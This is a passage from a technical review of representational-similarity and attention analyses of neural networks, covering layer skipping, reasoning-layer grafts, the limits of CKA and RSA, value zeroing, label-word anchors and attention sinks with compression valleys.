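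Csordás and colleagues examined the updates that layers add to the residual stream, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on 10 school mathematics problems. Relative to the stream, the updates became much smaller around the middle of the model, especially those from attention, and grew again only in the last few layers. Their direction changed at about the same depth. They pointed partly against the existing stream in much of the first half, which suggests erasing, and partly along it in the second half, which suggests strengthening what was there. If an update erases one thing and adds another, its overall direction could hide either effect.

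They then skipped one layer $s$ at a time and measured how much this changed the update from each later layer $\ell$:

$$\frac{\lVert \delta_\ell - \bar{\delta}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert \delta_\ell \rVert}$$

where $\bar{\delta}_\ell$ is the update after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Yet the later layers mattered about as much for the current prediction, so they seem to make separate adjustments to it rather than build on one another's results.

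In a second version, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. The effect dropped sharply halfway through the model. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers near the top. Some decline is unavoidable, since later tokens can receive a layer's output only through attention in a higher layer, and layers near the top have fewer layers above them. But that alone would make the effect decline gradually.

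This agrees with several similarity results. Wolfram and Schein found that the later layers resembled one another, and Fernando and Guitchounts found that successive states became more closely aligned in deeper layers. A growing residual stream could explain both observations, but the skipping experiments add evidence that the later layers have a different role, at least in Llama on this kind of problem.

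If a model solves a problem in steps, with each step using the result of the last, harder problems should depend more on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

$$d = \sum_\ell \ell\, \frac{e_\ell}{\sum_m e_m}$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on later tokens. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine.

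They infer that the model doesn't combine intermediate results in this way. That seems too strong, because they tested only 20 examples per level, and averaging over layers could hide a few that do build on one another. In transformers they trained from scratch on mathematics, later steps did use deeper layers in the examples they examined, so the architecture doesn't rule it out.

### Finding the layers that further training changed

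A comparison of the same model before and after fine-tuning controls for much of the confound from residual connections, because both versions have the same architecture. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT and XLNet changed the top layers most. When they froze the bottom layers during fine-tuning, performance was comparable, so the similarity scores had correctly indicated which layers could be left unchanged.

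In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that matter for reasoning. They compared six pairs of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, each a base model and a version trained to reason. They recorded activations at 11 sites inside the attention and feed-forward computations of each layer, then calculated CKA between every pair of sites in each model.

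A method called diffusion-map embedding then placed the sites along an axis so that those with similar patterns of CKA scores were close together. For each layer, Lee and colleagues averaged the positions $g_\ell$ of its sites and measured how far training had moved them:

$$D_\ell = \big| g_\ell^{\text{reasoning}} - g_\ell^{\text{base}} \big|$$

Researchers used 87 mathematics problems to select one run of neighbouring layers with large shifts for each pair. These runs covered 15% to 35% of the layers. The shifts had almost no correlation with how much each layer's weights had changed (median correlation −0.014).

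To test whether these layers mattered, the researchers copied the weights of each selected run of layers from the reasoning model into a matching model trained to follow instructions, without further training. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. Copying runs of the same size that didn't overlap the selected one lowered accuracy on average. On 413 problems not used in the selection, accuracy rose in five of the six models.

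The selected run also beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, although 10 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero. It did better than runs chosen by the change in weights or directly by the change in CKA scores. The graft results are therefore stronger evidence for this way of analysing the similarity matrix than for CKA in general.

The choice of inputs mattered a lot. When Lee and colleagues instead used AIME 2025 problems to select the layers, the graft beat random positions on those problems in only one of the six models.

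During the reasoning training of OLMo 3 7B, the shift in one group of consecutive layers closely tracked accuracy on the 87 problems (a correlation of 0.97), though two quantities that both rise during training will often correlate. By 12,000 steps, the pattern of shifts had almost reached its final form, and grafting these layers into the base model raised accuracy by 11.5 points. The gain from grafting was 14.6 points at 20,000 steps but only 6.9 and 8.0 points for the last two versions, although the pattern had hardly changed.

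## Whether similar activations imply the same computation

Layers with similar CKA scores can have different effects, as the late OLMo grafts showed, yet people often treat a high score as evidence of how a model works. Suppose layer 12 of one model and layer 15 of another have a CKA of 0.95. People might naturally infer that the two layers arrange inputs the same way, that this arrangement reflects what a network computes, and that the layers therefore compute the same thing.

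"Computing the same thing" can mean that two networks give the same outputs for the same inputs (the same function), or that they reach those outputs by the same steps. Inferring the same computation from a high similarity score and inferring a different computation from a low one need separate tests, because one inference can fail where the other holds.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

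Two layers may arrange one set of inputs alike and another set quite differently. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, demonstrated this with two artificial systems whose formulas they knew. One system's similarity between two inputs depends on the distance between them, and the other's depends only on the angle between them:

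$$\kappa_1(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \kappa_2(x,y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The two systems' similarity matrices were highly correlated on a set of birds and bicycles but not on a set of dogs and aeroplanes, where the correlation was low although neither system had changed. This happens because both systems separate groups of inputs near (3,1) and (1,3), which differ in position and direction, but only the first separates groups near (1,1) and (3,3), which lie in the same direction.

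The choice of prompts can also make layers look similar when they compute different things. If every prompt about law is long and every prompt about sport is short, a layer that tracks topic and a layer that tracks length will group the prompts similarly. Researchers can correct for length if they think of it, but Dujmović and colleagues warn that such corrections may not be enough when the confound is unknown. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of faces, where hair and eyes occur together, so a model that uses only the hair could resemble one that uses only the eyes.

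High similarity between early layers is especially weak evidence of shared computation, because these layers largely preserve similarities that already exist among the inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared three image classifiers with the same design. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, trained another on random labels so that it could only memorise, and left the third untrained. CKA between the networks' early layers was fairly high, but their filters looked completely different, and simple classifiers trained on their activations showed that the features were not equally useful.

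A high RSA score may be weak evidence of similar computation. In Khaous and Wisniewski's vowel study, pre-trained speech and audio models had a median RSA score of 0.90 with the known acoustic arrangement. Spectral features calculated by a fixed formula, with no learning, scored 0.85, and untrained networks scored 0.50. So two very different ways of processing sound can have scores only 0.05 apart.

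This gap depended more on which vowels were used than on which measure was used. Just changing which stretches of audio counted as vowels moved the gap in one language from −0.047 to −0.002. The ranking of models stayed the same under these choices, but the ranking of languages changed. Repeating the comparison on different inputs is therefore a much better check than using a second measure.

### Features that dominate the activations

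Even with well-chosen inputs, the arrangement of activations may mostly reflect one part of what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in networks that had to compute two features equally important to the task.

In their simplest experiment, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. A four-layer network had to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs:

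$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are on, so flipping any of the four changes the answer and none of them predicts it alone. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. After training, the network output both features correctly on every example it had not seen before.

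Lampinen and colleagues then examined the layer just before the outputs. At that point, the network had already computed both features and only had to read out a yes-or-no answer for each. They measured how strongly the layer represented a feature $f$ by predicting the centred activations $\phi$ from its value, which gives the share of variance that it explains:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_f f - \phi\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2}$$

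Here $W_f$ is the best linear predictor. The easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature was not clearly visible. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

The gap is so large because the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. The network had learned the easy feature almost immediately. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it.

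The network can also encode the hard feature in several ways, so Lampinen and colleagues measured how much variance all 16 patterns of its four inputs jointly explain. This measure covers any encoding based on those inputs alone. The gap remained large when the network learned both features at once, but vanished when it learned the hard one first. The order of learning and the variety of possible encodings therefore seem to explain most of the gap, and neither depends on how much a feature matters to the task.

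CKA makes the imbalance worse because it weights directions by variance. If the two features were separate directions with 50% and 5% of the variance, and we ignore the rest, deleting the hard feature would still leave a CKA of 0.995 with the original activations.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows similar effects with RSA. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar even to one another, and in some comparisons they were more similar to networks that computed easier features of the same inputs.

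These are small networks with artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers, where features that came earlier in the model's output also tended to be stronger. Some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reversed the bias. Canonical correlation would give both features equal weight, but it would also give that weight to directions that contain only noise.

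### What the activations leave out

Two layers could even have identical activations and still play different roles, because later parts of the model can use those activations differently. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proved a version of this for how training changes a model's output layer. For one example, the gradient is the product of the activation $a$ that enters the layer and the error $e$ at its output. The similarity between two gradients is therefore

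$$g \cdot g' = (a \cdot a')\,(e \cdot e')$$

RSA, SVCCA and CKA use only activations, so they give no information about the second factor. Suppose one task has the labels "yes" and "no", another has "true" and "false", and each softmax covers only its own task's labels. The two tasks' errors then have no nonzero coordinates in common, so the second factor is zero, and the tasks change the output layer in orthogonal directions even if their activations are identical. When the activations are identical, any measure based only on them must give this pair the same score as a task compared with itself.

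Sweeney also tested the problem in Llama-3.1-8B by keeping the prompts the same and changing only the label words. The goal was to choose the best source of training data for each new task. Choosing by activation similarity was correct 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that included the errors was correct 66.7% of the time. Activation similarity was competitive when the tasks came from naturally different domains.

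The theorem concerns training and the output layer, but a simpler version applies to any trained model. If two models have the same states after layer 20 and different layers above it, their CKA at layer 20 is 1 whatever those upper layers do.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, make a related criticism about the units within a layer. Instead of treating each input as a point, as RSA and CKA do, one can treat each unit as a point, described by its responses to all the inputs, and ask how the units are organised. Bertram and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and in half of them added a term that pushed units with the same preferred digit to respond alike. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. Compared with ordinary networks, the averages over 20 training runs were:

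| Measure | Ordinary training | Clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the first three differences was statistically significant. In the clustered networks, units with the same preferred digit were also more strongly connected to each other, and the pathways for different digits overlapped less. The networks differed slightly on blurred digits, so they didn't compute quite the same function outside the training data.

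All three standard measures ignore rotations, which mix a layer's units. How much this matters in a transformer depends on where the units are. Rotating the residual stream needn't change the model's behaviour, so how its individual coordinates are organised may mean little. Inside a feed-forward block, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so how the units are organised is part of how the block computes.

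Bertram and colleagues included a vision transformer but only compared different samples of its units. This comparison shows that the measures are insensitive to the choice of units, but it doesn't show that two transformers with matching scores work differently.

### Changing the score without changing the predictions

Davari and colleagues also showed how easily CKA can change while a network's predictions stay almost the same. Take a set of centred activations, leave a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs in place, and move the rest a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the old and new activations approaches

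$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the inputs that stay in place, $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal direction $i$, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions. If the next layer ignores the direction of the shift, nothing after it changes.

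With 10,000 inputs and 100 effective dimensions, moving the activation of a single typical input far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001. In a trained classifier, Davari and colleagues moved the activations for part of the data in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA fell to almost zero, but one linear classifier still classified both the original and altered activations with over 90% accuracy.

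They then retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen matrix of CKA scores between its layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.4% after they maximised the similarity between the first and last layers, 85.5% after they maximised it between all layers, and 85.4% after they minimised it. They also produced matrices that looked like a Christmas tree and a carrot, again losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. Vision transformers gave similar results.

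The first and last layers of a classifier compute very different things, so a network retrained to have high similarity scores between all its layers is evidence against inferring the same computation from similar activations. The retraining had moved part of one class far from everything else, much as in the theorem.

But Davari and colleagues trained the networks specifically to alter the CKA scores, which is not a goal of ordinary training. They say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, since these shifts may never arise in many applications. They are more worried about models whose training nobody knows or controls, such as those downloaded from the internet.

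### Whether different activations imply a different computation

Low similarity is also unreliable evidence of a different function. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, describe two networks that compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, but have negatively correlated distances. Such a pair is easy to build with two hidden units each:

| Inputs | Network A: "at least one on", "not both on" | Network B: "only the first on", "only the second on" | XOR |
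|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A computes the answer by adding its two units and subtracting 1, while network B just adds its two units. Network A puts the two mixed inputs at the same point and the two matching inputs far apart, and network B does the reverse. Their CKA is 0.2, and their RSA is −0.79 with Pearson correlation and −1 with Spearman correlation. These low scores correctly indicate that the networks take different steps, even though they compute the same function.

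Activations can differ even when the steps of the computation are the same. If we replace an attention head's $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and its $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, the head's output stays exactly the same, but its value vectors can be arranged very differently and have a low CKA with the originals.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, looked for such differences in a whole vision transformer with 22 million parameters. They measured how far a changed model's outputs had moved from the original's:

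$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

Near the original weights $\theta_0$, a small change $\delta$ gives a loss of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Moving the weights in directions where $H$ is almost zero hardly changes the outputs. Huang and colleagues repeatedly took a small step within those directions to lower CKA, then corrected any drift in the outputs.

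The final weights differed from the originals by only 1.3%. The model kept the same top prediction on the 512 images used in the search, and its accuracy on ImageNet classification fell by less than one percentage point. Yet the highest CKA between any of its layers and any original layer was lower than for every other trained vision model in the comparison, and even lower than for an untrained transformer. The share of nearest neighbours in common also fell, which suggests that the search did more than move a few inputs far away.

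So a very low CKA is compatible with nearly the same function. The experiment doesn't show whether the altered transformer takes different steps to compute it. The method did change the steps in small recurrent networks trained to remember three bits. The original network stored each of the eight possible memories as a fixed point in its state space. One altered network had no such fixed points, and its hidden state kept moving within eight separate regions while its outputs stayed stable. Some altered networks also lost the stored memory sooner or coped less well with disturbances, so matching outputs on the usual inputs didn't guarantee the same behaviour under other conditions.

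In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out when RSA scores reflect whether two networks compute the same function. They studied deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units. If the task alone constrains the weights, the hidden states can be rearranged freely, and RSA scores vary unpredictably whether or not the networks compute the same function. The scores become consistent only when another constraint forces a unique arrangement. Even then, different constraints can produce different arrangements for the same function.

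### When similarity guarantees the same function

The inference from similarity to function can be valid if similarity means something stricter than a high score. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define two representations, here called $U$ and $V$, as similar if each contains all the information about the input $X$ that the other does:

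$$I(X; V \mid U) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(X; U \mid V) = 0$$

The first term is the information about the input that $V$ adds once $U$ is known. If both terms are zero, anything that depends only on the input can be predicted equally well from either representation. A term can be nonzero even when the two representations agree on everything relevant to a task, because they may still differ in irrelevant details.

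A high CKA doesn't establish this condition. In the four-point example, CKA was 0.994 even though the later layer had deleted the plural label that the earlier layer contained. Two layers of the same model often fail the condition in this way, because the later layer may discard information. If a comparison includes the states of all tokens, the later layer can't contain anything new. But many comparisons use only the last token, whose later state also contains information that attention brought from other tokens, so the condition can fail in both directions.

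The definition also ignores how easily a model could extract the information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore offer a version that limits the readout, for instance to linear functions. Two layers that count as similar with a flexible readout may then count as different with a simple one.

One way to test functional similarity is to train a map from a layer of one model to a layer of another, then run the rest of the second model on the result. This is called stitching. One stitching score divides the stitched accuracy by the second model's normal accuracy, repeats this in the other direction, and takes the lower ratio. Unlike CKA, this tests whether later layers can use the information. But a powerful map could do some of the computation itself, and a high score still wouldn't show that the two models computed their activations by the same steps.

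### Whether hard tasks force models to align

A more ambitious defence, contravariance theory, holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so networks that solve a hard task should resemble one another internally. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove versions of this claim for networks that meet certain conditions.

They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, where the individual units match apart from their scale. Their first theorem connects the two. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. Then the share of matching units at the earlier layer is at least

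$$\frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}$$

where $d_\ell$ is the number of units and $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of nonlinear units that any network of that design needs there to bring its error down to $\varepsilon$. If a layer has 3,000 units and the task requires at least 2,400, at least 80% must match.

The argument is easiest to follow with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Each unit puts a corner in the function the network computes, where the unit's input crosses zero. A linear map can't create or remove a corner. If linear maps match the two networks both before and after the nonlinear step, the corners must be in the same places, so each unit that matters must have a counterpart.

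By another theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and have no redundant units, they are also strongly aligned at the earlier layers, except for a set of weights with zero volume. This would also support the converse inference, that networks whose important units are arranged differently compute different functions.

It would not rescue low CKA scores, however. Yamins and Nayebi note that copying a unit several times, or changing its scale, can alter raw RSA and CKA greatly without affecting the function. In the other direction, they show that a near-perfect CKA does guarantee a good match after rotation and scaling, which is a form of weak alignment. High scores can therefore support an inference about units, but only together with the theory's other conditions. Two separately trained language models seem to meet these only in part:

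| Condition | Two language models at corresponding layers |
|---|---|
| Both solve the same hard task | Roughly, if they predict similar text |
| A linear map matches their last layers, or two adjacent layers | Only approximately |
| The task needs most of the units, and none are redundant | Unknown |
| Training avoids the exceptional weights | Unknown |
| The units are ReLU or softplus | Often not; GPT-2 and Llama use other functions |

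Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions and expect the results to extend to other nonlinear functions. The lack of evidence about redundant units is more serious. They argue that large models probably use a good share of their units, since adding capacity keeps improving the models' predictions. But they say this needs testing, for example by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

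The altered vision transformer challenges the idea that the task alone makes models similar. Huang and colleagues suggest that trained models may resemble one another because training finds only a narrow subset of possible solutions. A defender of contravariance could reply that the transformer had redundant units, or that a linear map would still match its layers to the originals despite the low CKA. Fitting such a map on a large set of images would help settle this.

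The theory concerns corresponding layers of different networks, so it does not cover comparisons between two layers of one transformer. Where it does apply, its predictions differ across parts of the transformer. Individual units should match inside the feed-forward blocks, and attention heads should match apart from internal changes such as the one with $M$ above. Residual streams should match only up to a linear map, with no reason for single coordinates to correspond. Most studies of layer similarity record the residual stream, so even a very high score there would be limited evidence of shared steps without a comparison of the heads and feed-forward units.

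## Combining attention and activation geometry

Comparing representations across layers can show that the states at "cabinet" separate singular from plural sentences after layer 10 but not before it. The comparison doesn't show which token supplied the difference, or whether a head or a feed-forward block produced it. Attention weights can show that a head at "cabinet" gives 60% of its attention to "keys", but they don't show whether the head transfers the noun's number, its meaning or nothing useful. Several groups have therefore tried to measure both attention and representational similarity in the same model.

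### Silencing one token's value

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) introduced value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. To measure how much token $j$ affects token $i$ in one layer, they set $j$'s value vector to zero in every head, keep all the attention weights as they were, and recompute the layer. The score is how far $i$'s state turns:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(x_i,\ x_i^{\neg j}\big)$$

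where $x_i^{\neg j}$ is the state without $j$'s message. They then divide the scores for each receiver by their total, so that they sum to 1 like attention weights.

The recomputed state has passed through the feed-forward block, which message lengths and ALTI leave out. Keeping the attention weights fixed also avoids a problem in Voita and colleagues' blocking experiment, where the attention removed from one token went to the others.

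In the toy case, token 3's old vector has length 0.8, and the messages from tokens 1, 2 and 3 have lengths 0.07, 0.3 and 0.2. If token 2's message is at right angles to the other vectors, which all point the same way, and we ignore the feed-forward block and normalisation, token 3's new state is (1.07, 0.3). Removing token 2's message turns this state by a cosine distance of 0.037, while removing token 1's turns it by only 0.0002. Dividing each token's distance by the sum of all three gives token 2 95% of the influence, although it received only 10% of the attention.

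The cosine doesn't measure changes in length, though. If token 2's message points directly against the rest, the state's length shrinks from 1.07 to 0.77 but its direction stays the same, so token 2 scores zero. ALTI also gave a score of zero to a message that cancels something. In a real layer, the feed-forward block might turn some of that change in length into a change in direction.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on BERT-style models, using sentences in which one known word determines the form of another, as a subject does for its verb. Their scores identified that word better than earlier scores based on attention weights or vector lengths. Value zeroing was an advance on reading the weights because it changed the model and measured the resulting change in another token's state. But a change in that state need not change the prediction, and zero is an unusual value for the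 model to receive.

More recent experiments replace a token's hidden state with another plausible one and measure the prediction. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) replaced one answer in a multiple-choice prompt with another of the same number of tokens. He copied only the replacement's hidden states, at one layer, into a run on the original prompt, then scored the replacement's full text alongside the original answers. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement became the top choice in about one in ten examples. The copied states therefore carried information about a particular answer that later layers used, which a change in cosine similarity alone wouldn't establish.

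### Label words as anchors

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of measurement to study in-context learning, in which a language model performs a task after seeing examples of it in the prompt. A prompt might contain several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review without a label.

Wang and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight. In early layers, the highest-scoring connections ran from the text of each example to its label word. In later layers, they ran from the label words to the final position, where the model predicts the missing label. So the label words seemed to act as anchors, first collecting information about the examples and then supplying it to the prediction. To test this, the researchers blocked attention involving the label words.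 Blocking it in the first few layers disturbed the predictions much more than blocking it in the last few.

The geometry enters through the keys. If $t$ is the final position and $a$ and $b$ are two label words, the softmax makes the ratio of their attention weights in one head

$$\frac{A_{ta}}{A_{tb}} = e^{\,q_t \cdot (k_a - k_b)/\sqrt{d_k}}$$

If the two keys are identical, the head gives both labels equal attention whatever the new text is about, so it can't favour the correct one. A difference between keys also has no effect if it lies at right angles to every query. Wang and colleagues therefore measured distances between keys along the directions in which queries vary most. In GPT2-XL, they used these distances to predict which of six question categories the model would confuse, and the pair with the closest keys was the one it confused most.

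Six categories give only 15 pairs, and close keys might not cause the confusion, since similarity in meaning between two categories could produce both. The blocking experiment is stronger evidence that information passes through the label words than the distances are that close keys cause the errors.

Later research has found similar two-stage patterns without relying specifically on label words. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) cites an account of Gemma-2 2B in which early layers write context into the positions of the examples, and later layers gather it into a representation of the task. The paper's own analysis of heads, described below, supports a similar division between heads that prepare information and heads that retrieve it.

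### Attention sinks and compression

Skean and colleagues found that the tokens of a text spread over fewer directions in a model's middle layers, a pattern others have named the compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, linked the valley to attention sinks. They proved that one hidden state with a very large norm is enough to produce the valley.

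Stack one text's hidden states as the rows of a matrix $X$. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's state $x_0$, and let $R$ be the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. The square of the matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the greatest total that the squared components of all the states can reach along any one direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, the first token contributes all of $M$. The other tokens contribute $\alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well they align with it. The best direction must do at least as well, so

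$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{M+R} \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}$$

If the first token's squared length is 99 times the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, then $c = 99$ and at least 99% of the total squared length lies in one direction, even if no other token points that way.

Suppose a text has 101 tokens and the first token's state is about 100 times as long as each of the others. This gives $c = 99$. If the other 100 states have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, the entropy of the whole matrix is 0.10. Without the first token it is 4.61, the highest possible value for 100 states. The matrix therefore looks almost completely compressed, although 100 of its 101 states are spread out as widely as they can be.

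The guarantee also depends on the length of the text. With the same first token and 10,000 other tokens, $c$ falls to about 1 and the theorem guarantees only about 50%. Two studies of the same model could report different amounts of compression just because one used longer texts.

#### The ablation in Llama 3 8B

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. From one layer to the next, changes in the length of the first token's activation vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and a correlation of 0.58 with changes in the sink rate. The sink rate is the share of heads where the first token receives at least 30% of the attention on average.

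They then changed the model. In Llama 3 8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token and left everything else in place:

| Measurement in later layers | Normal model | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | falls to 0.02 | stays at 0.4–0.5 |
| Sink rate | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |
| Length of the first token's state | at least 100 times that of other tokens | within twice that of other tokens |

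The two main results have different value as evidence. Entropy had to rise a great deal once the longest row of the matrix was reduced to an ordinary length, so the ablation mainly confirms that the theorem's conditions hold in Llama. The theorem doesn't cover attention, so it doesn't imply the loss of the sink. That loss shows that this model's sinks depend on what one feed-forward block does to one token.

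Other models produce the long state in different ways. Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M build it up in several stages, and removing one stage reduces the compression only partly. Gemma 7B starts with long states everywhere and shortens all but the first. In some models, the sinks persist after the compression disappears.

Training experiments confirm that a sink doesn't require a massive activation. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a 7-billion-parameter model had a largest activation of 3,818, and 46% of its heads had sinks by the paper's measure. Three changes to normalisation reduced the largest activation to between 92 and 520, while the share of heads with sinks stayed between 42% and 61% and the models predicted text slightly better. This doesn't contradict the ablation, because a model trained without massive activations can learn to mark its sink in another way.

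#### What remains without the first token

The theorem and the ablation both concern a matrix that includes the first token. To find out whether the model compresses the content of a text, a researcher should delete that token's row and recalculate the entropy. Removing the token from the prompt is a different experiment, because it changes how the model processes the rest of the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that leaving out the special start token eliminates massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models, but makes all the Gemma models tested worse at predicting text.

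Eliasof's measurements give an indirect answer. He studied 14 language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, centred the token states and calculated their effective rank, $e^H$ for an entropy of $H$, which can be read as a number of directions. In 99.97% of cases, the rank was lowest somewhere between the first and last sampled layers. When he scaled every centred state to the same length, so that no token could dominate by size, the share was still 91.3%. With this scaling, the rank rose by an average of 15.9 directions after the minimum, compared with 23.2 without it.

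This suggests that length doesn't account for all the compression, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Eliasof sampled only five depths, so a random profile would have its minimum at one of the middle three about 60% of the time. The first token can also affect the result through the average he subtracted. In the 101-token example, centring shifts each of the other 100 states by about its own length, all in the same direction. States that were at right angles then have cosines of about 0.5, and scaling them afterwards doesn't undo this.

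The location of the minimum also points to the first token. Eliasof found the lowest rank in Qwen2.5-7B about 11% of the way through the model, around the fourth of its 28 layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces the massive activations in this model to the feed-forward blocks of the fourth and fifth layers. Eliasof also found that, at the minimum, feed-forward blocks lowered the rank and attention raised it in all six combinations of model and benchmark he checked.

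The most direct test comes from protein models, which process amino acid sequences instead of words. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) first included boundary tokens in its analysis, then excluded them as outliers because their state vectors had very large norms. Excluding them raised the effective dimension, but the representations still expanded and then contracted. So boundary tokens can distort the amount of compression without causing all of it. It is still uncertain whether this holds for Llama or Qwen, which are different models trained on different data.

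Compression in the middle layers isn't inevitable. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) compares an ordinary language model, whose entropy falls almost to zero in the middle layers, with one whose layers vary in width. In the second model, entropy falls in the early layers, before the layers narrow, and doesn't collapse in the middle.

#### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide a model into three phases based on the length of the first token's state vector. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention is spread widely and mixes information between tokens. From about 20% to 85%, the first token's state is very long, many heads attend mostly to that token, and little information mixes between tokens. In the remaining layers, the other tokens' states grow until the first token's state is less than ten times as long, and heads attend more to specific positions, such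 as the current or previous token.

They connect these phases to what each layer is useful for. Simple classifiers trained on hidden states worked best at 25% to 75% of the model's depth. When they applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate states, predictions of the next word improved all the way to the last layer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed mostly flat until about the middle and then rose. This helps explain why researchers who measure different tasks disagree about which layer is best.

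The phases describe changes in attention and activation length fairly well, but the claim that mixing largely stops in the middle has weaker support. The evidence is that attention rows become more concentrated, with their average entropy falling from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge that this score can't distinguish a head that attends to a sink from one that attends sharply to a single relevant word. In Jin and colleagues' lookup tasks, most jumps along the best path occurred about 70% of the way through the Qwen3 models, well inside the phase in which mixing should be limited. A few heads could still move the information a prediction needs while most heads move very little.

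These results also don't settle whether compression makes middle layers good for classification. Eliasof's experiment with copied states shows only that information about particular answers remains where the rank is lowest.

He also tested the compressed layers directly by keeping only the strongest 25% of the directions in which token positions varied. At the layer with the lowest rank, this reduced accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. However, when he repeated the test at nearby layers, the damage to the later arrangement of the answers peaked within one layer of the lowest-rank layer in only one of 12 settings. The results support a role for that group of layers, but not a special role for the most compressed one.

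### Average attention and average states

Adler and colleagues combine attention with activations more completely, by predicting one from the other. They first follow the average state of each vocabulary entry, such as the average over every occurrence of "October" in a large collection of text, rather than its state in individual sentences. Their method predicts how attention and the feed-forward blocks move these averages from layer to layer.

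#### Deriving the update

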